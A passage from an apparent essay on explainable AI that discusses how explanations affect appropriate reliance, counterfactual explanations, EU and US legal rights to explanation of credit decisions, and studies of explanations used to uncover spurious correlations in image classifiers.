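Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions and initially disagrees with the AI on 40 of them. The AI is right on 25 of these and the user on 15. The table shows what might happen without explanations, with persuasive explanations and with informative ones (all the numbers are invented).

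| Explanation | Switches when the AI is right | Keeps own answer when the AI is wrong | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 25 (RAIR 60%) | 9 of 15 (RSR 60%) | 24 of 40 |
| Persuasive | 22 of 25 (RAIR 88%) | 3 of 15 (RSR 20%) | 25 of 40 |
| Informative | 22 of 25 (RAIR 88%) | 12 of 15 (RSR 80%) | 34 of 40 |

With persuasive explanations, the user switches in 34 cases instead of 21. This corrects seven more mistakes but introduces six new ones, a net gain of one correct answer. The user ends up with 25 correct answers, the same as if they had accepted the AI's answer every time. A researcher who measured only agreement with the AI would report a large success.

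The one-case gain also depends on the AI being more accurate than the user. Suppose the AI is right in 15 of the 40 cases and the user in 25, with the same rates as before. The user would get 24 answers right without explanations and about 18 with the persuasive ones. With informative explanations, the user would get about 33 right, because they help the user tell good advice from bad.

Something like the persuasive pattern appeared in real data in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), where explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than feature-based ones, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. The pattern did not appear when Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, with no significant change in RSR. Average trust ratings were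 almost identical with and without the highlights, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the improvement.

Measuring only accuracy can mislead too, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show with a simple formula. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and *A* the share of its advice that a person follows. If the person can't tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy is

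*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

If an AI is right 70% of the time, a person who follows half its advice will be right 50% of the time. If an explanation makes them follow 90% of it, their accuracy will rise to 66%, even though they are no better at spotting errors. They would do better still by always following its advice.

Recording a first decision also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that, at work, many people see the advice together with the task, and that a person who has committed to an answer may cling to it.

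Fok and Weld have a deeper objection to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. An AI might give a loan officer identical advice about two applicants with identical records, one of whom repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, the officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, though nothing distinguished the applicants beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when people follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. This is a fairer way to judge an officer, but the two rates remain useful for comparing explanations, since bad luck affects people with and without explanations alike. Because of that luck, nobody should expect either rate to reach 100%.

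### Persuading and informing

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) complain that many researchers design explanations to win trust. A typical paper shows images in which the model seems to use the same parts of an object as a person would, encouraging readers to conclude that the model is sound. Lipton's warning about methods tuned to satisfy people also applies here.

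Freiesleben and König distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. Someone who knew only that the bank had refused an applicant with two late payments could write a good justification without seeing the network. People often justify their own actions this way, but Freiesleben and König don't think that makes it acceptable for machines. They fear that XAI could become a "trustwashing machine".

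Some developers have an incentive to let this happen. Schemmer and colleagues compare them to financial advisers who earn a bonus on certain products and so have no incentive to help clients tell good advice from bad. A company selling a diagnostic model to hospitals may be in the same position.

One reply is that this criticism does not show that the goal is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues explicitly include warranted distrust in the goal, and Freiesleben and König agree that explanations should help people decide whether to trust a model. This reply seems right, but it makes how researchers test explanations much more important. If they count higher trust as success, they will favour persuasive explanations, whatever they intended.

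Another reply is that some persuasion is justified, because people do reject good advice and an explanation that wins them over can prevent mistakes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that this would reduce unjustified rejections without an equal rise in overreliance. Fok and Weld also see a use for persuasive explanations where the AI outperforms people but the rules require a human decision. Both proposals require someone to know in advance that the AI deserves more trust than it gets. If that person is wrong, nothing protects the user from trusting the AI too much, as the example with the weaker AI shows. Anyone who does have good evidence of the AI's performance could show it to the user instead of a persuasive explanation.

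Freiesleben and König want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they give the model's actual reasons, whereas Fok and Weld think that for a single decision this matters less than whether the user can check the answer. Each position suits a different kind of task. If an AI proposes a path through a maze, the user can check that the path is correct without knowing how the AI found it. A loan officer has no such check on whether an applicant will repay and must treat the explanation as evidence about the model, so a false explanation could mislead the officer. Lending, sentencing and much of medicine involve predictions that nobody can check when the decision is made, so Freiesleben and König's stricter standard applies to most of the decisions that worry people.

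They propose choosing a purpose first and then a test that fits it. If the purpose is calibrated trust, researchers should at least check whether people become better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but found no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

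### How studies measure appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it through people's behaviour. Ten counted how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice, which the review calls the traditional view. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and the remaining two assessed whether the AI's influence on people's decisions was beneficial or harmful.

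Most studies reported several measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, a measure that doesn't show how they reached them. Thirteen measured overreliance (misuse), but only eight measured underreliance (disuse). Ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine reported relative self-reliance (RSR).

The term "overreliance" can stand for different quantities, so comparing rates across studies requires checking the formulas. In the table, the user without explanations gave up a correct answer in 6 cases. If the user and the AI also agreed on 10 wrong answers, the traditional view counts all 16 as overreliance, out of 25 cases of wrong advice, or 64%. Schemmer and colleagues' approach leaves out the agreements and gives 6 out of 15, or 40%. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the 6 by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%.

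The participants and systems also limit what the studies can show. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited laypeople or online crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. In half of the studies, the researchers acknowledged that giving people tasks outside their expertise was a problem. A crowd worker judging a stranger's loan application for a few cents risks little, so by Jacovi and colleagues' definition may not be trusting the AI at all. The effects on appropriate reliance were mixed, and the review lists both feature-based and example-based explanations among the interventions that made no difference.

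Nearly all these measures assume that a question has a known answer and that people either accept or reject the advice. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no fixed correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice is a clear case. It also cites earlier evidence that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. RAIR and RSR can't detect that problem even when there is a correct answer, because they exclude every case in which the user and the AI agree from the start.

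## The view that explanations should give people control over decisions

Appropriate reliance matters to people who receive a model's advice. The refused loan applicant receives a decision instead, and knowing exactly how far to trust the bank's network doesn't help much if the applicant can't do anything about the refusal. Many lawyers and some XAI researchers therefore want explanations to give people control. They use the word for several powers, which belong to different people.

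The person affected by a decision may want to contest it or to get a different result next time. Contesting helps correct errors. A loan applicant may be the only one who knows that a recorded late payment never happened, but won't have a reason to check the record unless they know that late payments counted. Some legal theorists also value the chance to argue back as a matter of dignity, even if the decision stands. People may also want a different result next time, which researchers call *recourse*, when the decision contained no error. In that case, the applicant accepts the bank's rule and wants to know how to satisfy it.

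An operator, such as a loan officer or a doctor, may want to override the system. Operators see each case before any harm occurs, but to use their knowledge of it well, they need to know what the system has already taken into account. For example, a doctor may think a model's estimate of bleeding risk is too low because the patient takes a blood thinner. If the model already includes the drug, raising the estimate would count it twice. Overriding also takes time, skill and permission, which no explanation can provide. A loan officer who has one minute per file, or whose manager penalises disagreement, has little control however good the explanation is.

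A public authority that wants to hold the system's owner to account can compare groups of applicants, as in the earlier example of age discrimination. It can also demand confidential documents and impose penalties. If a comparison reveals a gap between groups, explanations can show which inputs produce it. The authority can then ask the owner to justify using those inputs, and replying that the network made the decision is not enough.

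Developers talk about controlling models too, but they mean changing the model itself, not its decision about one person.

### The smallest change that would alter a decision

The best-known proposal for giving control to the person affected is *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). They want an explanation to help people understand a decision, contest it, or see what to change for next time, and they argue that people can do all of this without access to the model's internal logic. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that the loan was refused because their income was £30,000, and that they would have been offered it with an income of £45,000.

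With a counterfactual explanation, the applicant doesn't have to understand a network with millions of parameters, and the lender can keep most of its model secret. Wachter and colleagues want model owners to give counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, including those made partly by a person.

Their method turns training around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's parameters. To find a counterfactual, a program holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the data, looking for the altered input x′ that solves

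min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term is the penalty for missing that output, and the second is the distance between the real and the altered data. λ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, the program solves for x′, increases λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

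Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. For income, it is the median of people's distances from the median income. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people vary a lot on that feature. Adding up absolute differences also favours changes to only a few features, which are easier to explain.

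Suppose a lender approves a loan if

2 × income (in tens of thousands of pounds) − 3 × missed payments

is at least 4. An applicant with an income of 3 and one missed payment scores 6 − 3 = 3, and the lender refuses. An income of 3.5 would have brought the score to exactly 4. With no missed payments, the score would have been 6.

For example, if both features have a MAD of 1 and the number of missed payments is held at one, the best compromise with λ = 1 is an income of 3.375, which gives a score of 3.75 and still fails. With λ = 10, the income is 3.4875 and the score is 3.975. As λ grows, the income approaches 3.5.

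If the program can also vary the missed payments freely, it will find a closer but meaningless answer, two-thirds of a missed payment. That brings the score to 4 at a distance of only 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the higher income. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a dataset that coded race as 0 or 1, for which their program produced fractions and negative numbers. They held the feature at each permitted value in turn and kept the closest result. Here, keeping the missed payment requires raising income by a distance of 1/2. Removing it is a distance of 1, provided the lender also counts any score above 4 as a success. The income of 3.5 is therefore the nearest counterfactual.

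The raise is the nearest change only by this measure. If incomes varied less, with a MAD of 0.4, the same raise would have a distance of 1.25, and removing the missed payment would be the smaller change. The result would be different even though only other people's incomes had changed, not the applicant or the model. The formula also fails if more than half of all people have no missed payments, because the MAD for missed payments is then zero and the formula divides by it. The lender then has to choose another scale, and that choice affects what it tells the applicant.

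### Changes that nobody can make

The formula does not account for what an applicant can change, so its suggestions will include undoing a missed payment if the distance is small enough.

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They then looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For one Black student, the changes were raising the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and changing the race to white.

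This counterfactual is useless as advice but valuable as evidence, because it shows that the prediction depended on the student's race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since, as Wachter and colleagues warn, a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a decision depends on. For the white students in the same experiment, the counterfactuals changed only the exam score, although the network was using race for everyone.

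Recourse and contestation therefore need different searches. When searching for recourse, the lender should exclude whatever the applicant can't change, such as age, race and past payments, but it should include these when searching for grounds to contest the decision. An applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment needs to know that the error decided the case, and excluding race would hide the sign of discrimination.

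Even possible changes can have side effects. An applicant might raise their income by changing jobs, but a lender whose model also counts time in the current job might then refuse them because the job is new. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such causal connections. They argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build, and that treating each feature separately suits someone checking a file for mistakes. This argument is good for contestation but weaker for recourse, because the applicant then has to make the change and deal with its effects.

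They recommend offering several different counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one. That would help applicants whose circumstances differ, but the lender will normally choose which ones to offer, and it could name income every time and never mention the postcode. Applicants also can't rely on the advice indefinitely, because it describes the current model. Someone who spends two years raising their income to £35,000 may return to find that the lender has retrained the model and moved the threshold.

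### The European right to an explanation

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has since ruled that it does contain one.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives them access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears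 only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's non-binding introduction, so scholars disagreed about whether people had a right to an explanation.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) arose after a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it gave her, including a score, indicated very good credit. An explanation can hardly help someone contest a decision if it describes a different result from the one that led to the refusal.

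A Viennese court asked the CJEU how much the agency had to disclose. A court-appointed expert wanted the agency to hand over the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that the woman could check this information.

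The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and of its result. It said the main purpose of this right is to let people challenge decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The system's owner must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Providing a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The owner must still explain the system even if it is complicated. The agency also had to account for any difference between its real assessment and the one it had shown the woman.

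The judgment also gives counterfactuals some legal support. The CJEU said the Viennese court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the woman how far different data would have changed the result. But one counterfactual probably isn't enough in every case. An applicant who is told "An income of £35,000 would have sufficed" doesn't learn that the lender also used their age, for example, and the CJEU wanted people to know which of their data had been used.

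The CJEU also held that EU law rules out a blanket exclusion for trade secrets, such as an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise one. An owner who believes that an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

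This makes the person's control depend partly on the authority's. The woman can check whether her own data are correct, but she may not be able to check whether the explanation matches the model. The GDPR gives an authority the access to do so, because it can obtain all the information it needs for its work and its staff are bound to secrecy. However, it may lack the expertise or the time.

In principle, a lender can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, since it is then no longer based solely on automated processing. The CJEU made this harder in an earlier case, SCHUFA. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, a credit score counts as an automated decision in itself under that ruling if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The decision may still fall outside Article 22 if a loan officer genuinely considers each file and often departs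 from the score. In that case, giving the officer more control reduces the applicant's right to an explanation.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. The law firm White & Case reported in the summer of 2026 that the amendments were still under negotiation.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 86 lets people who suffer a significant adverse decision ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's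 role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 could help the applicant whose file a loan officer has considered, because it covers decisions that people base on a system's output as well as fully automated ones. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

As of December 2026, most of this is not yet in force. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them, taking effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is in the earlier group. The AI Act therefore doesn't yet oblige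 a lender's supplier to design systems that people can override.

It is less clear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the right appears to have begun in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are in the postponed sections. Until a court or an amendment settles this, an applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.

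### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

Lenders in the United States must explain why they refuse credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer's application must send an *adverse-action notice* that states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a compliance guide, quotes the regulation's statement that citing internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

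The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If a model used the age of the applicant's car, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

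Lenders may choose the reasons in different ways. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons.

In the earlier example, the applicant gets 6 points for income and −3 for the missed payment. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with those who just pass, who average 5 points for income and −1 for missed payments. The applicant falls short only on missed payments, by 2 points, so the notice would list missed payments. If the lender instead uses the average for all applicants, 8 points for income and −1.5 for missed payments, the shortfalls are 2 and 1.5, and income becomes the first reason. Both notices are lawful and accurate, but the first omits income, which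 is the only thing the applicant could still change. A list of reasons is therefore a poor substitute for a counterfactual if the aim is recourse. It is more useful for contesting the decision, because an applicant who sees "missed payments" at least knows which record to check.

In a 2023 circular, the CFPB said these notices are meant to help prevent and identify discrimination, and to let consumers correct mistakes or improve their credit. The agency withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with one from 2022 about credit decisions based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, points out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations remain the same, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give applicants the actual reasons for its decision.

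A more recent amendment to Regulation B affects accountability. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendment took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could count as discrimination because of its unequal effects on a protected group. Explanations and statistics can still reveal such a rule, but an authority can no longer treat its effects alone as a violation of Regulation B.

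### When explanations discourage appeals

Laws of this kind assume that people who understand a decision will be better able to challenge it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found that explanations can also make people less inclined to challenge decisions. In the study, as described in ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 adults in the UK imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

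Explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. The researchers attribute the rise in trust to people feeling fairly treated and, above all, respected. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

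The researchers regard the result as good news for courts, and they may be right. Some people appeal because nobody has told them why they lost. If an explanation convinces them that the ruling is sound, they avoid the cost of an appeal and the court has more time for other cases. People also exercise control when they decide, for good reasons, not to appeal. And a court that gives reasons treats people with respect whether or not they appeal.

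But fewer appeals can mean that more errors go uncorrected. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and 60 appeal, including 12 of those 20. A reassuring explanation that made everyone a quarter less likely to appeal would reduce the number of appeals to 45, including 9 against wrong rulings. An explanation that helped people recognise mistakes might reduce the number to 40 but raise appeals against wrong rulings to 16. A researcher who measured only the average intention to appeal would see a fall in both cases, even though the first explanation reduces people's control and the second increases it.

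In the Dublin study, reassurance seems to explain much of the drop in people's intention to appeal. A general account of how an AI system operates gives little information about whether it got a particular case right, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for the account of the outcome. The importance of respect also supports this reading, since a court can be respectful and wrong. However, the average intention stayed above the middle of the scale in every group, so the explanations reduced people's intention to appeal but did not eliminate it. The participants also had no real case to lose, so it is hard to say how actual litigants would behave.

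Courts that use AI would still need appeals to catch its mistakes. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of the legal arguments could sway every major AI model they tested, as Scottish Legal News reported in 2026. A person who lost because the other side had a better lawyer might have good grounds for an appeal, but wouldn't learn why they lost from a general description of the system.

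The press release includes no comparison between sound and flawed rulings, which would show what kind of explanation the participants received. Researchers could give some participants a correct ruling and others a ruling with a mistake, such as a wrong date or an ignored document. If explanations support control, they should make people with the flawed ruling more likely to appeal, even if appeals fall overall.

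## The view that explanations should help developers find faults and learn from models

Some researchers think explanations are most useful to the people who build and test models, because a successful appeal corrects only one decision. If a bank's database stores missing debt ratios as zero, the model will keep misjudging applicants until a developer finds the fault, and the applicants it wrongly approves have no reason to complain. These researchers also hope to learn from models that outperform every human.

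### Two cultures

In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) argue that XAI mixes two cultures with different aims. Their BLUE XAI serves customers, patients and other lay users, and deals with responsibility, law, trust and ethics. Their RED XAI serves developers and researchers who want to explore data and debug models. The colours come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find its weaknesses.

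A lay user usually reads an explanation after a model has made a decision about them, and needs it to be simple. Developers usually read explanations during training and can cope with complicated ones, provided the explanations are faithful to the model and they can act on them. Biecek and Samek complain that reviewers often expect tests on a wide range of users, which makes methods for experts hard to publish.

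They also object to judging an explanation by whether it matches an expert's. Suppose a model detects tumours in X-rays, and a heat map, which colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output, highlights something other than the tumour. The explanation method may have failed, or the model may be using the wrong part of the image. A developer needs to know if the model is doing this, but a method tuned to highlight tumours would hide it.

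Biecek and Samek accept explanations that justify decisions but want more methods for questioning models. They found that the most cited surveys of 2023 mostly discussed the concerns of lay users. They admit that the division between the two purposes is rough. One of their main examples of RED XAI is the paper *Why Should I Trust You?*, and a developer who finds a fault in a model has also found a reason to distrust it. Developers are users too, so anyone who claims that explanations help them find faults still has to test this on developers. This is consistent with Biecek and Samek's own view that a method is good if it brings its audience a measurable benefit.

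### Judging explanations by the decisions they change

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) define a similar standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call interpretability research *actionable* if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. An action is a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. For example, retraining a model after reading an explanation would not count as an action in this sense if the bank was going to retrain it anyway.

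Actionability has two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers describe the action, and *validation* is how well they have shown that it works. Researchers studying the bank's network might suggest that their findings "could make lending fairer", which is neither concrete nor validated. They might instead recommend storing missing debt ratios as missing rather than as zero, which is concrete but untested. If they made this change and measured fewer bad loans, their work would score highly on both dimensions.

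Orgad and colleagues think much of the field's work is not actionable enough. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged 21.8% of submissions as insufficiently actionable. One strict reviewer was enough to flag a paper, so the figure is hard to interpret. But the share across the whole field is probably higher, because these researchers had chosen to submit to a workshop on the subject.

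Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives. A researcher can publish a new method without showing that anyone can use it, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Researchers also tend to compare interpretability methods only with each other. Orgad and colleagues want comparisons with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording a language model's instructions or training it further. They cite the AxBench benchmark, in which these two alternatives often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

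David Bau, a researcher who defends curiosity-driven work, objects that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. An example in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* supports him. A 2021 paper described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory and recommended no specific action, but later researchers built on it to edit the facts a model had stored. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't expect every paper to be actionable immediately. Their standard of actionability suits fault-finding better than basic research, because a developer looking for faults already has an action in mind.

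### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known fault that explanations have uncovered was in a model that recognised horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older Fisher vector classifier. Both had excellent accuracy on a standard set of 9,963 photographs.

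To explain the decisions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a feature attribution method. In a neural network, LRP starts with the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a unit has a share of 2 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 1.5 and 0.5, respectively. At the end, every pixel has a number, and the numbers add up to the output score. A version of LRP also works for Fisher vector classifiers.

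The heat map of a horse photograph highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. Lapuschkin and colleagues then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse images in the collection but rarely on others, a pattern nobody had noticed before.

They then tested the suspicion by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". A heat map alone could be wrong about the model, whereas these edits show directly what the output depends on.

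The tag is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Researchers call a model that depends on one a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Ordinary testing often misses such faults. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, so accuracy stays high until the model is used on different data.

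Looking through thousands of heat maps by hand takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to group them, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heat maps with spectral clustering, a standard statistical method.
4. Check the eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces. A large jump from one to the next suggests that the groups are well separated.
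5. Show the few resulting groups to a person.

This produced four groups for the horses. The heat maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two, they highlighted the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other.

SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepted only square images, so a program had padded the edges of images that weren't square. Photographs of aeroplanes mostly had plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to use the resulting padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the fault.

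A person still has to decide which groups are faults. A model that uses hurdles to recognise horses might suit a developer who sorts photographs of show-jumping, but it would not suit one who needs to detect loose horses on a motorway.

### The wolf and the husky

In the horse case, experts used explanations to find a fault in a model they were studying closely. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether other people could find a fault too. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

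The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate machine learning course. Each saw ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same images with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single input and shows which parts of the image mattered most.

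| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped students identify the snow. The drop in trust is weaker evidence because there was no sound classifier for comparison, so the students might have become more suspicious of any model. No separate group looked at the images twice without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from the second look, although 12 students had already mentioned snow at the first. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later study using images of huskies and wolves, which included uninformative explanations to check whether any explanation simply makes people pay more attention. These made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers than no explanation did, so attention alone is unlikely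 to account for the benefit.

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained two classifiers to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One had learned from headers, authors' names and other details peculiar to the training messages. It scored 94.0% on the usual test but only 57.3% on new web pages. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many of these details, scored 88.6% on the usual test and 69.0% on the new pages. Anyone who went by the usual test would have picked the worse classifier. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of both classifiers' predictions, and most picked the better one. The task suited explanations well, because anyone can see that an author's name is a poor reason for classifying a message as atheist.

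### Planting faults on purpose

Successful cases can't show how often explanations miss a fault, because nobody reports a fault that nobody found. Researchers can measure this by planting faults and checking whether explanations reveal them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, did so with a range of feature attribution methods and four faults:

| Planted fault | What the attributions showed |
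|---|---|
| Every bird in front of sky, every dog in front of a bamboo forest | They highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels on 10% of the training images | Heat maps of mislabelled images looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Trained weights replaced with fresh starting values | Several methods, including some variants of LRP, barely changed when the network's higher layers lost their training |
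| Images of a kind the model had not been trained on | Heat maps sometimes looked normal, though the ranking of the pixels was very different |

The background fault was the only one they revealed reliably. This makes sense, since only that fault involved using the wrong part of the image. A wrong label doesn't change where the bird is, so the heat map of a mislabelled bird may still highlight the bird.

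People did less well than the table suggests. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling a model that recognises dog breeds. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Models with the background fault got a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended the model. They firmly rejected models with the other faults, mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong. People may not be able to reject faulty X-ray models in the same way, because most can't check the answers.

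All of this assumes that the tester knows what might be wrong. A second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), covers cases where the tester doesn't. One of its models estimated a child's age group from hand X-rays. The researchers added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the tag, stripes or blur to other images changed its answer to the age group that signal had marked in training more than 85% of the time.

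The attributions highlighted the tag when the tester examined images that contained it, but images without the tag gave the tester no usable sign that the model relied on it, since a heat map can't highlight something that isn't in the image. The blur was hard to detect even for a tester who knew about it. The attributions also often highlighted the tag in models that didn't use it.

Adebayo and colleagues then gave 200 people a sound or a faulty model to rate on the same scale, and told only some of them that there might be spurious signals. Participants who hadn't been told gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them less confident but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among those who had been told, only the group using TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below 3, at 2. TCAV measures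 how far a model's output depends on a concept chosen by the user, so someone has to think of testing the tag.

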